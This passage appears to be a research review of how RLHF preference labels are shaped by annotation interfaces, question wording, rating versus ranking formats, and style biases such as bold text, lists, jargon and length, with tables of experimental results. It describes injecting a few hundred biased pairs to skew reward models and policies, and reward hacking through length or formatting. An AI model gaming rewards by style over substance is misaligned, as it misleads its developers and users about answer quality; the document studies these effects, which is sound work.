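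Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge by partial return, but people given no special training or question wording tended to judge by regret. In two of the control groups, about 69% of labels favoured the route with lower regret, while only about 54% favoured the one with higher partial return.

### How the labels became a policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned a reward with one weight for each feature of the game, such as a coin or a brick square. They fitted the weights with the same kind of loss as an ordinary reward model, and entered every pair a second time in reverse order so that the reward could not learn an order effect. A planning algorithm then computed the best policy for the fitted weights. This step had no starting model and no KL penalty, so it is the limiting case of strong optimisation. A small error in the weights may leave the best route unchanged, but a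 slightly larger one can change it completely.

The researchers scored each policy by the true rules, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9. They split each dataset into equal parts in ten random ways, fitted a reward to every part, and counted the near-optimal policies. They compared the resulting curves by eye, without a statistical test, so the last column of the table shows only the direction of each difference.

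| What changed | Statistic it was meant to favour | Labels that agree with the statistic (control → changed) | Near-optimal policies compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic shown on screen | Partial return | 48.6% → 75.3% | More often |
| | Regret | 55.9% → 75.8% | More often |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 53.7% → 75.5% | Less often |
| | Regret | 68.8% → 75.4% | More often |
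| Training in a different game | Partial return | 60.0% → 86.3% | More often |
| | Regret | 72.9% → 72.6% | More often |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 54.8% → 65.2% | More often |
| | Regret | 69.9% → 68.7% | More often |
| Wording, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% → 69.4% | More often |
| | Regret | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

### Showing the statistic on screen

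In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's partial return while they compared routes, 43 saw its regret, and 42, the control group, saw neither. All three groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. Even the control group had seen both statistics during practice, so the groups differed only in what they saw on the screen when they chose.

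Agreement with partial return rose by 27 percentage points and agreement with regret by 20 (p < 0.01 for both). If the display's only effect was to determine some of the labels in favour of the route with the higher partial return, it would have to determine about 52% of all labels to produce the first rise. The learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did, except at the largest training size, where the partial-return group only matched the control group.

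Some of this improvement may come from differences in the pairs each group labelled. One route ended early in 46% of the partial-return group's pairs, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's. Such pairs are unusually informative about the reward and may also be easier to judge. The later experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs.

Developers could not use this display in practice, because they would already need to know the true reward. The closest practical equivalent is showing annotators a model's output first. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, this shifted people's choices strongly towards the suggested tags.

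### Training people to use a statistic

The second experiment had ten people per group, each of whom labelled 50 pairs. The two training groups each learned to calculate one of the statistics, practised on pairs with feedback, and were told which mistakes to avoid. The partial-return group, for example, was warned against choosing a route because the van looked likely to score more later. The question also changed (in that group, to "which path has the highest score so far?"), so the result combines the effects of training and wording.

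Training moved the labels towards both statistics (p < 0.01). Training towards regret also improved the learned reward, but training towards partial return made it worse, even though the labels fitted the algorithm's assumption much better.

The likely reason is that most of the comparisons could not rule out rewards that lead to a different best policy. If both routes have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward of every move raises both partial returns by 6, and the predicted label stays the same. But the best policy changes, because an ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, and the van would do better to drive around indefinitely than to deliver anything. Only pairs in which one route ends early, and so has fewer moves, can rule out such a reward, and only 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind.

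Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 50 pairs, labeled by computer from the true rules, in which one route reached the destination early and the other did not end. Rewards fitted with partial return then produced near-optimal driving more often in every group. The failure therefore came at least partly from missing comparisons, not only from the training's effect on people's answers.

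The labels from people who had learned to use regret worked well even when the algorithm wrongly assumed partial return. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, the researchers suggest that the algorithm then learns to give the best moves a reward of zero and all other moves a negative reward, so a van that maximises this reward still drives well. A change of interface can therefore help or harm depending on which algorithm uses the labels, and a better fit between labels and algorithm does not guarantee a better policy.

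The training also led some people to give labels they didn't fully endorse. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people who had learned the partial-return rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. Yet about three-quarters of the labels from people who had learned the partial-return rule followed it.

The samples are small and selective. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test, or who preferred a route ending at a sheep to one that did not. This removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, and 1 of 11 from the regret group. Annotators who understand the task less well might respond differently to the same training.

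A follow-up experiment tested whether the training would carry over to another game. People learned a statistic in the delivery game and then compared routes in a space game with different rewards, again with ten people per group. Training towards partial return raised agreement from 60% to 86%, but training towards regret had no effect on labels. People in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and less confidence in calculating the statistic, so they may have been too tired to apply it. Their labels also had less room to improve, since the control group already favoured the route with lower regret 73% of the time.

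Rewards learned from the regret group's labels nonetheless produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's. The labels may have become more informative in a way the agreement rate does not measure, or the difference between the curves may be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Changing the question's wording is the intervention closest to ordinary annotation. Each group of nine people had the same introduction to the game and labelled the same pairs. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to favour partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to favour regret. The researchers had proposed several wordings and voted among themselves to choose these.

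Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2% (p = 0.016), the rise expected if the wording determined 23% of the labels. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect on agreement with regret, which fell from 69.9% to 68.7% (p = 0.71), although the paper's summary table marks this as a trend in the intended direction. Both wordings led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question did.

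The evidence for the first effect is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the test treats all labels as independent although each person supplied about 48. If the correlation between one person's labels were 0.1, the group's 437 labels would be about as informative as 76 independent ones, and a ten-point difference would be only about 1.3 times its standard error.

The last experiment added tunnels that move the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good decision when the destination is far away, even if the van comes out in a worse place. Regret measures only the quality of that decision. A third statistic, the change in expected return, also includes the outcome. It is the points earned on the route plus the change in the best expected score from the van's position. In a game without chance, it ranks routes exactly as regret does.

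Each group of ten people answered one of three questions: the control question, a question about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to favour the change in expected return. Neither new wording significantly moved labels towards its target. The "to start with" wording unintentionally made the labels fit regret significantly better, and it also improved the learned reward when the algorithm assumed the change in expected return. The decision-making question led to better policies with the larger training sets but equal or worse ones with the smaller sets.

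Across both experiments, only one of the three new wordings significantly moved labels towards the statistic it was designed for. Wording is therefore an unreliable way to steer annotators, and a developer can't tell which way a question will tilt the labels without testing it against an alternative on the same pairs.

### What annotators expect of the agent

Instructions can also change labels by changing what annotators believe about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road because it is shorter, but a car that learns from this preference and drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

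In their human study, simple priming about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour people preferred. Simulations then showed that labels based on mistaken beliefs can produce worse policies, and that assuming a perfect agent is often a mistake. The evidence for an effect on policies comes from the simulated labels, not from the primed participants' labels.

The best belief for an annotator to hold is therefore a realistic one about how well the agent will perform after training. The best belief approaches perfect performance only if labels are unlimited and error-free and the agent can learn any policy. A note on the annotation screen that overstates a model's ability could lead annotators to favour riskier behaviour, while one that understates it could make the policy too cautious.

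### From the delivery game to language models

The distinction between partial return and regret mostly disappears in ordinary chatbot training. When two routes start at the same place and both run to the end of the game, no future score remains, so the same route scores better on both statistics. A complete answer to a prompt is like a finished route, and language-model training usually treats it as a single step. The distinction matters again when annotators compare unfinished work, such as the first part of a long conversation or of an agent's task, because they could reward either what the model has achieved so far or how well it has prepared for the rest.

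The learning problem is also much easier in the game. Its reward has only a few weights, whereas a language model's reward depends on many features that occur together. The researchers also knew the true rules, so they could tell whether the learned reward had improved or worsened. A developer who rewords a question for chatbot annotators may see the reward change without knowing whether it has become more accurate.

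Annotators with the same goals can give different labels when the screen or the question changes, and this difference can remain after a reward is fitted to the labels. That finding carries over, but the size of the effect does not, because the policies in the game came from exact planning and the evidence on wording comes from a few dozen people. Someone could also change the screen or the question to steer a model on purpose.

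### Ratings against rankings

A more common choice in language-model training is whether annotators score answers one at a time or compare them side by side. Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) collected both kinds of label for answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They used 500 pairs of answers. One group of 13 people scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the answers in each pair, choosing one or calling them equal. Four people judged each item. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons, so that an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4.

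The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved ties:

| Verdicts of the two formats | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Both equal | 13.3% |
| Scores tied, comparison picked a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores picked a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues also found that one annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others' 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called the pair equal. Under the same rule, the two formats match 63.1% of the time. The 59% disagreement rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the format changed people's judgments. These figures don't rule out an effect of format, however, since verdicts pooled from three people should match each other more often than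 a single person's verdict matches a pooled one.

GPT-3.5, a language model used as a second annotator, provides a cleaner test because the same model gave both kinds of label. The two labels disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, but they favored opposite answers on only 8.9%. The scores were tied on 57.4% of pairs, in many cases because GPT-3.5 scored coarsely, giving most answers a 5 or a 6.

The annotators' explanations suggest that people also apply different standards when they score answers separately than when they compare them. One prompt asked for a question of 15 to 30 words with a blank to fill in. Neither answer complied, and the second was far too long. People who scored the answers separately checked them against the instructions and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of the two explained that it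 read like a riddle and that the first was boring by comparison.

In another test, people scored both answers from 1 to 7 while looking at them together. Their verdicts disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of pairs, although the scale was the same. Seeing a second answer may change how people use a scale, but this figure, like the main result, has no baseline for how often separate scores disagree when collected twice.

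### Each format favours its own model

Bansal and colleagues then tested how the two formats affected a reward model and a policy. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. There were too few human labels for training, so people only judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new prompts.

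When people compared answers side by side, Alpaca-7B alone won 33.9% of the time. Selecting answers with the score-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selecting with the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 5.0 percentage points with the score-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one. The comparison-trained model thus looked clearly better under side-by-side comparison and about equal under separate scoring. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point gap under separate scoring could easily be due to chance.

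The reversal was clearer in a check that used a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The comparison-trained version won 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared answers, and the score-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 scored them. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the scores to comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, which tested whether their original use of different loss functions had caused the difference.

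The effect was smaller when they trained a policy. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the best of 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, then took a single answer from the resulting model. The comparison-trained version led by 1.3 points when GPT-3.5 compared answers, and the score-trained version led by 1.0 when GPT-3.5 scored them. The directions match the earlier results, but both differences are within sampling error. On this evidence, the labelling format changes which answers a reward model selects, but it is unclear how much of that change carries over to a trained policy.

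The results also matter for evaluation, because a developer who trains a model on comparisons will probably test it with comparisons too. If the format biases both sets of labels the same way, the bias will look like an improvement in the test. Testing with a second format can reveal the discrepancy, but it can't show which format is right.

### Later evidence on the two formats

Later work with human annotators found much closer agreement. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between people's preferences and the difference in the helpfulness scores they had given the two answers. Comparisons still added detail, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. The procedure partly explains the closer agreement, because the same people gave both scores and preferences with both answers in view and could keep the two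 consistent. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, different people did the two tasks, and those who gave scores saw one answer at a time.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each format. The best model trained on scores reached 93.0 on a standard benchmark, and the best trained from scratch on comparisons reached 92.7. Reward models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, so these two might still reward different styles. The team trained policies only with comparisons, or with a reward model that had learned from both formats, so their experiments don't show how the choice of format affects policy behaviour.

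Comparisons cancel out personal differences in how people use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people judged aesthetic quality both by comparing items and by scoring them separately. Each person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for separate scores. Each person's average score ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. If strict and lenient annotators score answers from different models, a reward model trained on the raw scores could learn the annotators' scoring habits as if they were differences in quality.

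But comparisons can also make annotators more sensitive to style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open language models as judges. They took answers a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. A rewritten answer then won about 35% of the time when the judge compared it with the other answer, and about 9% when the judge scored the two separately.

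A second test partly addresses the possibility that the rate of change was low only because separate scores are too coarse to register small differences. The four judges had to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions. When both answers followed all of them, the judges gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing the same answers, although ties were allowed. They decided most of these comparisons by something other than the stated criterion, often assertiveness or length.

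Shuffling the order of the answers cannot remove this bias, because it depends on a feature of the answers themselves. Tripathi and colleagues measured only AI judges' labels, so the effect on people and on trained policies remains unknown. If people behave similarly, asking them to compare answers would increase the reward for style most when the two answers are equally good, and forbidding ties would strengthen the effect.

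Developers who have both scores and comparisons can reconcile them, but must decide which to trust. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, measures the conflict as the share of pairs in which the scores and the comparison favour opposite items. This measure excludes ties, so the rate for the human labels of Bansal and colleagues would be 14.2% instead of 59.4%. The paper's method then adjusts the scores until none contradicts a comparison. This corrects errors in the scores where the comparisons are right, but copies bias into the scores where style has swayed the comparisons.

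## Bold text and lists, in injected pairs and in ordinary data

Tripathi and colleagues measured how style affects preference labels, but they did not train a reward model or a policy on those labels. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did both for formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They supplemented a preference dataset with pairs in which the answer with bold text or a list always won, trained reward models on the combined data, and trained policies against several of those models. Because the researchers assigned the added labels themselves, the experiment measures how far a known bias carries through to reward models and policies. Measuring how much ordinary labels favour formatting requires other data.

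### A few hundred added pairs

The base data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers written by several language models. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deleted every pair in which either answer contained one of the formatting patterns, which left 71,600 pairs. The 2025 text instead describes a filter based on the gap between the two scores, but the 2024 preprint and the results caption in both versions describe the deletion.

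Each added pair consisted of a chatbot answer that contained bold text or a list and a copy with that formatting removed. The formatted version always counted as the preferred answer. A test set of 200 pairs for each pattern, built the same way, measured how often a reward model scored the formatted version higher. A reward model with no bias toward either version would do so about half the time.

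| Added pairs, as a share of the base data | Approximate number | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

These reward models each received added pairs for only one pattern. Another reward model received added pairs for both, at 0.70% for bold and 1.40% for lists, and it preferred bold 83.0% of the time and lists 80.0% of the time.

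The first 100 list pairs raised the preference for lists by about 20 percentage points, and the next 900 added only 8. The preference for bold text hardly changed at first, then rose by 22 points between 250 and 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the small changes but not the two large ones. The paper gives a single figure for each number of injected pairs, and it's unclear whether repeating the training would produce the same curves.

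*SteerRM* (2026) suggests why a few hundred examples among 71,600 can teach a reward model to prefer bold text. It examined reward models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler components. One component responded to the asterisks that mark bold text in passages as different as staff profiles and house adverts. Components for formatting sat in the early layers and transferred well between reward models. If a network can already detect bold text before it sees any preference labels, the added pairs only have to teach it to score bold text higher.

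The percentages in the table show how often the formatted version scores higher, regardless of the margin. Since the two versions have the same content, a bonus of 0.01 for bold would be enough to win every test pair. A figure of 88% therefore shows that the reward model favours bold fairly consistently, but not the size of the reward gap, which determines how far a policy moves.

### What three training methods did with the same reward model

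For the main policy experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the reward model whose training data included both kinds of added pair. They started with a model that had learned only from example answers and rarely used bold text, and trained it in three ways on about 60,000 prompts.

In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on all of these pairs at once. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and each round used answers from the model trained in the previous round. In PPO, the reward model scored fresh answers from the current policy throughout training.

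| Policy | Answers with bold | Odds of bold multiplied by | Answers with lists | Odds of lists multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | | 27.0% | |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 12 | 44.8% | 2.2 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 79 | 46.9% | 2.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 99 | 55.6% | 3.4 |

For both bold and lists, the reward model scored the response with the pattern higher in about 80% of test pairs, but every method raised the odds of bold far more than the odds of lists. Bold probably increased the reward by more than lists did. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that bold tended to dominate when they added both patterns in equal amounts, so they used twice as many list pairs. Lists may also have increased less because many prompts don't suit them.

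Iterative DPO amplified the tilt more than offline DPO partly because it kept producing new mixed pairs. The starting model used bold in about one in 270 answers. If bold were equally likely on every prompt, only 1.8% of its sets of five answers would include at least one with bold, so the reward model could rarely favour it. At the 4.2% rate that offline DPO reached, 19% of sets would. A second round of sampling therefore creates about ten times as many opportunities per prompt to reward bold, whereas offline DPO continues to learn from the starting model's answers. For lists, 79% of the starting model's sets would already include at least one answer with a list, so new samples could add fewer such opportunities.

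The results fit this account. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did after 60,000. Sampling from the updated model had a large effect on formatting, while tripling the number of answers from the starting model had little.

Iterative DPO also moved the point from which the KL penalty measures change. After each round, the newly trained model became the reference model. If every round reached its exact optimum, the policy after k rounds would be

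$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y|x)\; e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so three rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033. Actual training fell well short of this. Three rounds that each multiplied the odds of bold by 12 would have raised them about 1,700-fold, and the measured increase was 99-fold.

The PPO result is harder to interpret because PPO both learned from fresh answers and penalized the policy less for moving away from the starting model. Its KL coefficient started at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The PPO policy used far more bold text than the offline DPO policy but only slightly more lists. The main evidence that fresh sampling amplifies a bias is therefore the iterative DPO result, to which the moving reference model also contributed.

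### How much of the rise came from the added pairs

These three runs have no control trained against a reward model without the added pairs, and some of the extra formatting would probably have appeared anyway. Zhang and colleagues list two models that other teams trained from the same starting model, using reward models fitted to larger and more ordinary preference datasets. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, while the one trained with PPO used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. So ordinary preference data can lead to more bold text than the added pairs did.

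A second experiment included the missing control. It used offline DPO to train Llama-3-8B-it, a finished chat model that already used bold and lists in about half of its answers, against four reward models. Bold and lists both became more common in all four cases, even when the reward model had seen no formatted answers. Adding bold pairs made the increase in bold larger.

The reward model trained without added pairs may have scored formatted answers higher because answers with lists and bold headings also tended to be more complete. In matched pairs, it scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time, which is only about two standard errors above an even split, so there is little evidence that bold text alone raised its scores.

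Best-of-N produced a much smaller change. With the same chat model and the reward model that had received both patterns, raising N from 1 to 256 increased the share of answers with bold from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If formatting had mainly determined which answers scored highest, the best of 256 would have contained bold on almost every prompt where the model sometimes used it. Other qualities evidently influenced the reward more.

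A developer relying on AlpacaEval, the standard benchmark, would not have noticed any of this. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 compare a model's answers with reference answers. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% for the starting model to 21.4% for offline DPO, 28.8% for PPO and 33.1% for iterative DPO, and the use of bold text increased in the same order. The score does not adjust for formatting, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5% of matched pairs, counting ties as half. Scores on a set of school mathematics problems changed much less, from 76.9 to between 73.6 and 80.5. Some of the gain in win rate may be real, but the benchmark can't separate it from the judge's preference for formatting.

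### Less than 1% of which pairs

Zhang and colleagues report that less than 1% of biased data can give a reward model a significant bias. This is correct as a share of all pairs, of which the added pairs made up 0.7%. But their share of mixed pairs determines the reward gap, and that share was close to 100% because the filter had removed every other pair with formatting in it, leaving no labels in the base data to contradict the added ones.

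The same 500 pairs would matter less in data where lists are common. In one unfiltered version of UltraFeedback, with 61,135 pairs, 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of rejected answers contain a list. If the formatting of one answer is unrelated to that of the other, about 26,400 pairs have a list in only one answer, and that answer is preferred in 57.7% of them. Adding 500 pairs in favour of lists would raise this to 58.5%. Bold text is rarer, so the effect would be larger. Under the same assumption, about 3,400 pairs have bold text in only one answer, and adding 500 pairs in favour of bold would raise the share in which that answer is preferred from 54.7% to 60.5%.

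Offsetting the existing labels would take many more pairs. Lists appear in 6.6 percentage points more of the preferred answers than of the rejected ones, or about 4,060 pairs. Evening the split would require adding that many pairs in which an answer without a list is preferred to one with a list. This figure doesn't depend on how many of the existing pairs have a list in only one answer, because pairs with lists in both answers add equally to both sides.

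Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model without the filter, in what they describe as otherwise the same setup. It preferred bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, compared with 83.0% and 80.0% after filtering. If that setup included the added pairs, the ordinary mixed pairs strengthened the preference for formatting, as expected, since they already favored it. The experiments show that a few hundred labels are enough to create this preference when nothing in the data opposes them, but not how much 500 pairs would change in a normal dataset, because there is no unfiltered reward model without the added pairs for comparison.

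### Formatting in ordinary labels

In several public datasets, formatted answers tend to be preferred, although no one planted that preference. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each pattern appeared in preferred and rejected answers. Their counts can be used to estimate how often the formatted answer wins when only one of the two is formatted, again assuming that the formatting of the two answers is unrelated.

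| Dataset | Who chose | Bold, preferred and rejected | Bold wins mixed pairs (estimate) | Lists, preferred and rejected | Lists win mixed pairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 7.6% and 4.5% | 63% | 38.8% and 31.7% | 58% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2% and 2.6% | 55% | 34.5% and 27.9% | 58% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed sources | 2.4% and 1.7% | 58% | 15.0% and 10.8% | 59% |
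| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8% and 16.8% | 79% | 61.7% and 50.0% | 62% |

The estimates are probably somewhat low. A prompt that leads one model to write a list is likely to lead another to do the same, so fewer pairs contain one formatted and one unformatted answer than the calculation assumes. The formatted answer must therefore win a larger share of those pairs to produce the same difference.

UltraFeedback's labels favour bold text least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 first scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the preferences were then derived from those scores. If so, this would be the kind of presentation effect that Bansal and colleagues looked for when they compared ratings with rankings, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

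None of these figures separates formatting from the quality of the answers. A feature can also come to be rewarded merely because it accompanies better answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point this out for length in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, since more detailed answers are both more popular and longer.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which formatting changed GPT-4's ranking of two answers. For a question about the length of the shadow cast by a building 60 metres high, GPT-4 ranked a plain answer below a slightly more rigorous one. When the same plain answer had bold headings, GPT-4 ranked it above the rigorous one.

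How strongly a reward model prefers a pattern in matched pairs does not closely follow how often its training labels favor that pattern. FsfairX, a public reward model trained on the RLHFlow data, preferred the bold version of an answer 95.5% of the time and the list version 68.5% of the time. By the table's estimates, answers with bold text win 58% of mixed pairs in that data, and answers with lists win 59%. Something other than the labels' average preference must explain the difference, such as how easily a network detects each pattern, or how often the training data used lists where they were unhelpful.

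### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on the same matched pairs. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They began with 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which had been used to train all four reward models they tested. When only one answer in a pair had a list structure, that answer was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human choices.

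They then created pairs that differed mainly in one feature. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote an answer to a question and rewrote it to add more of the feature, for example by making it more structured. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to take the feature out again. They compared only the two rewritten versions. Rewriting leaves traces of its own, such as smoother phrasing, and if only one of the two answers had been rewritten, a reward model might respond to those traces instead of the feature.

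For each feature they made 100 pairs and collected three human judgements on each, taking the majority verdict. They report two statistics. Writing y for the version without the feature, y′ for the version with it, and h for the human verdict (1 if the majority preferred y′, otherwise 0),

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(y_i') > r(y_i)\big]$$

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbf{1}\big[r(y_i') > r(y_i)\big] - h_i\,\Big|$$

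Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. If the reward model and the human majority each preferred the structured version in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, both would have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration would be 100%.

On average, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. The figure in the training labels was 65.5%, but the results do not support the conclusion that the reward models amplified the annotators' preference for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues do argue more generally that standard training magnifies small patterns in the data.

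### From 65.5% to 89.5% without amplification

The two percentages come from different kinds of pairs. In the training data, the paired answers differ in content, so an answer with a list can lose because it is wrong or incomplete. In the rewritten pairs, the content is nearly the same, so the outcome can depend on structure alone. When people judged the rewritten pairs, their majority vote favoured the structured version as often as the reward models did.

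A reward model that had learned the labels perfectly would also be expected to show a higher percentage than the labels do. A 65.5% share of wins corresponds to a reward difference of 0.64. If a reward model added 0.64 to every structured answer, it would score the structured version higher in 100% of pairs with identical content, because skew measures only which score is higher. By that standard, 89.5% is somewhat low. The same reasoning applies to FsfairX and bold text.

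Majority voting also makes the human figure more extreme. For structure, an average of 80.7% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority. If annotators disagreed with the majority equally often whichever version won, they individually chose the structured version about 74% of the time, and majority voting raised this to roughly 90%. The remaining difference between 74% and 65.5% is small enough that the change of pairs could explain it.

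Reward models and people disagreed on few of the structure pairs, about 15% according to one passage of the paper and 12.6% according to another. But they would have disagreed on only 19% if each had independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time. The reward models therefore matched people's overall preference for structure well, but were only slightly better than chance at identifying the few cases where people preferred plain prose.

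People's preference for structure may itself include a presentation effect. The instructions asked annotators to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which could have led them to give formatting more weight than they normally would. The study didn't test this with a second group given different instructions. The appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure. If the study actually used that prompt, the plain versions may have kept some of their structure.

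### Jargon and vagueness

The results for jargon differ from those for structure. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while the human majority chose it only 20.9% of the time. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the two disagreed, was above 50%. Unrelated choices made at these rates would disagree on 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon were essentially useless for predicting what people preferred.

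The reward models failed to learn a dislike of jargon rather than learning a strong liking for it, and the training labels may explain why. The labels slightly favoured jargon (54.4% of mixed pairs), perhaps because more knowledgeable models tend to use more technical terms. Fitting a reward model to those labels would not teach it to penalise jargon. When GPT-4o added technical terms to an answer without adding expertise, people noticed that the answer was harder to read, but the reward models had been trained on few such examples.

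Miscalibration on vagueness was also above 50%. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, often when humans preferred the more specific one. For a question about research on clarification questions, the vague version was a long bulleted list of broad themes, while the specific version described particular models and methods. The vague version also had more structure, which shows how hard it is to change one feature alone. The human judgments are also a weaker standard here. The questions required knowledge of the field, so the researchers judged these pairs themselves instead of using paid annotators.

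Removing ties and three-way splits left only 85 to 98 pairs per feature, so the human percentages have a standard error of three to five points. The gap between 47.5% and 20.9% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between features could be. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so they did not measure how much jargon or vagueness would reach a policy.

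### Length as a learned preference

Length was the first of these learned preferences to attract attention. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an influential 2024 result by Singhal and colleagues. They trained a chatbot with a reward based only on answer length and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting model. Since the improvement was measured by preference for the answers, the result implies that both the reward models and the evaluations of that period favoured long answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists writing style, especially length, as the most common way for a policy to earn reward without giving better answers.

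Bharadwaj and colleagues found a gap between people and reward models on length too. Reward models chose the lengthened version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, extra length had a correlation of −0.09 with human preference and 0.67 with the reward models' preferences. The correlation with human preference was similar in the sample of training data, so the labels don't obviously explain the gap. A reward model can therefore favor length even when the labels, on average, show almost no preference for it. The reward models may have learned to reward detail or completeness, and then scored longer responses higher even when the extra words added neither.

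Not all newer reward models favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether lengthening the correct answer to a question changed how often a reward model preferred it to an incorrect one. Length affected every model, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance when both answers had their normal length, but usually chose the correct answer once it was longer, so it was choosing by length rather than correctness. Several newer models had the opposite bias and could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and appear to have created a preference for short ones.

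The size of the preference also varies. *PIKA* (2025) had a reward model choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The preferred answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and length had a correlation of 0.31 with reward. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right. But the reward model chose the longest answer on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and training a policy would amplify even a moderate preference like this.

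Length may also stand in for several more specific habits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for one reward model's choices on 50 pairs and kept those that held up when the answers were rewritten to test them. The six it kept included redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The last two need not make answers longer, so a developer who tracked only word counts would miss them. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives an example of the harm in focusing on length alone, in which penalising it during training made answers shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

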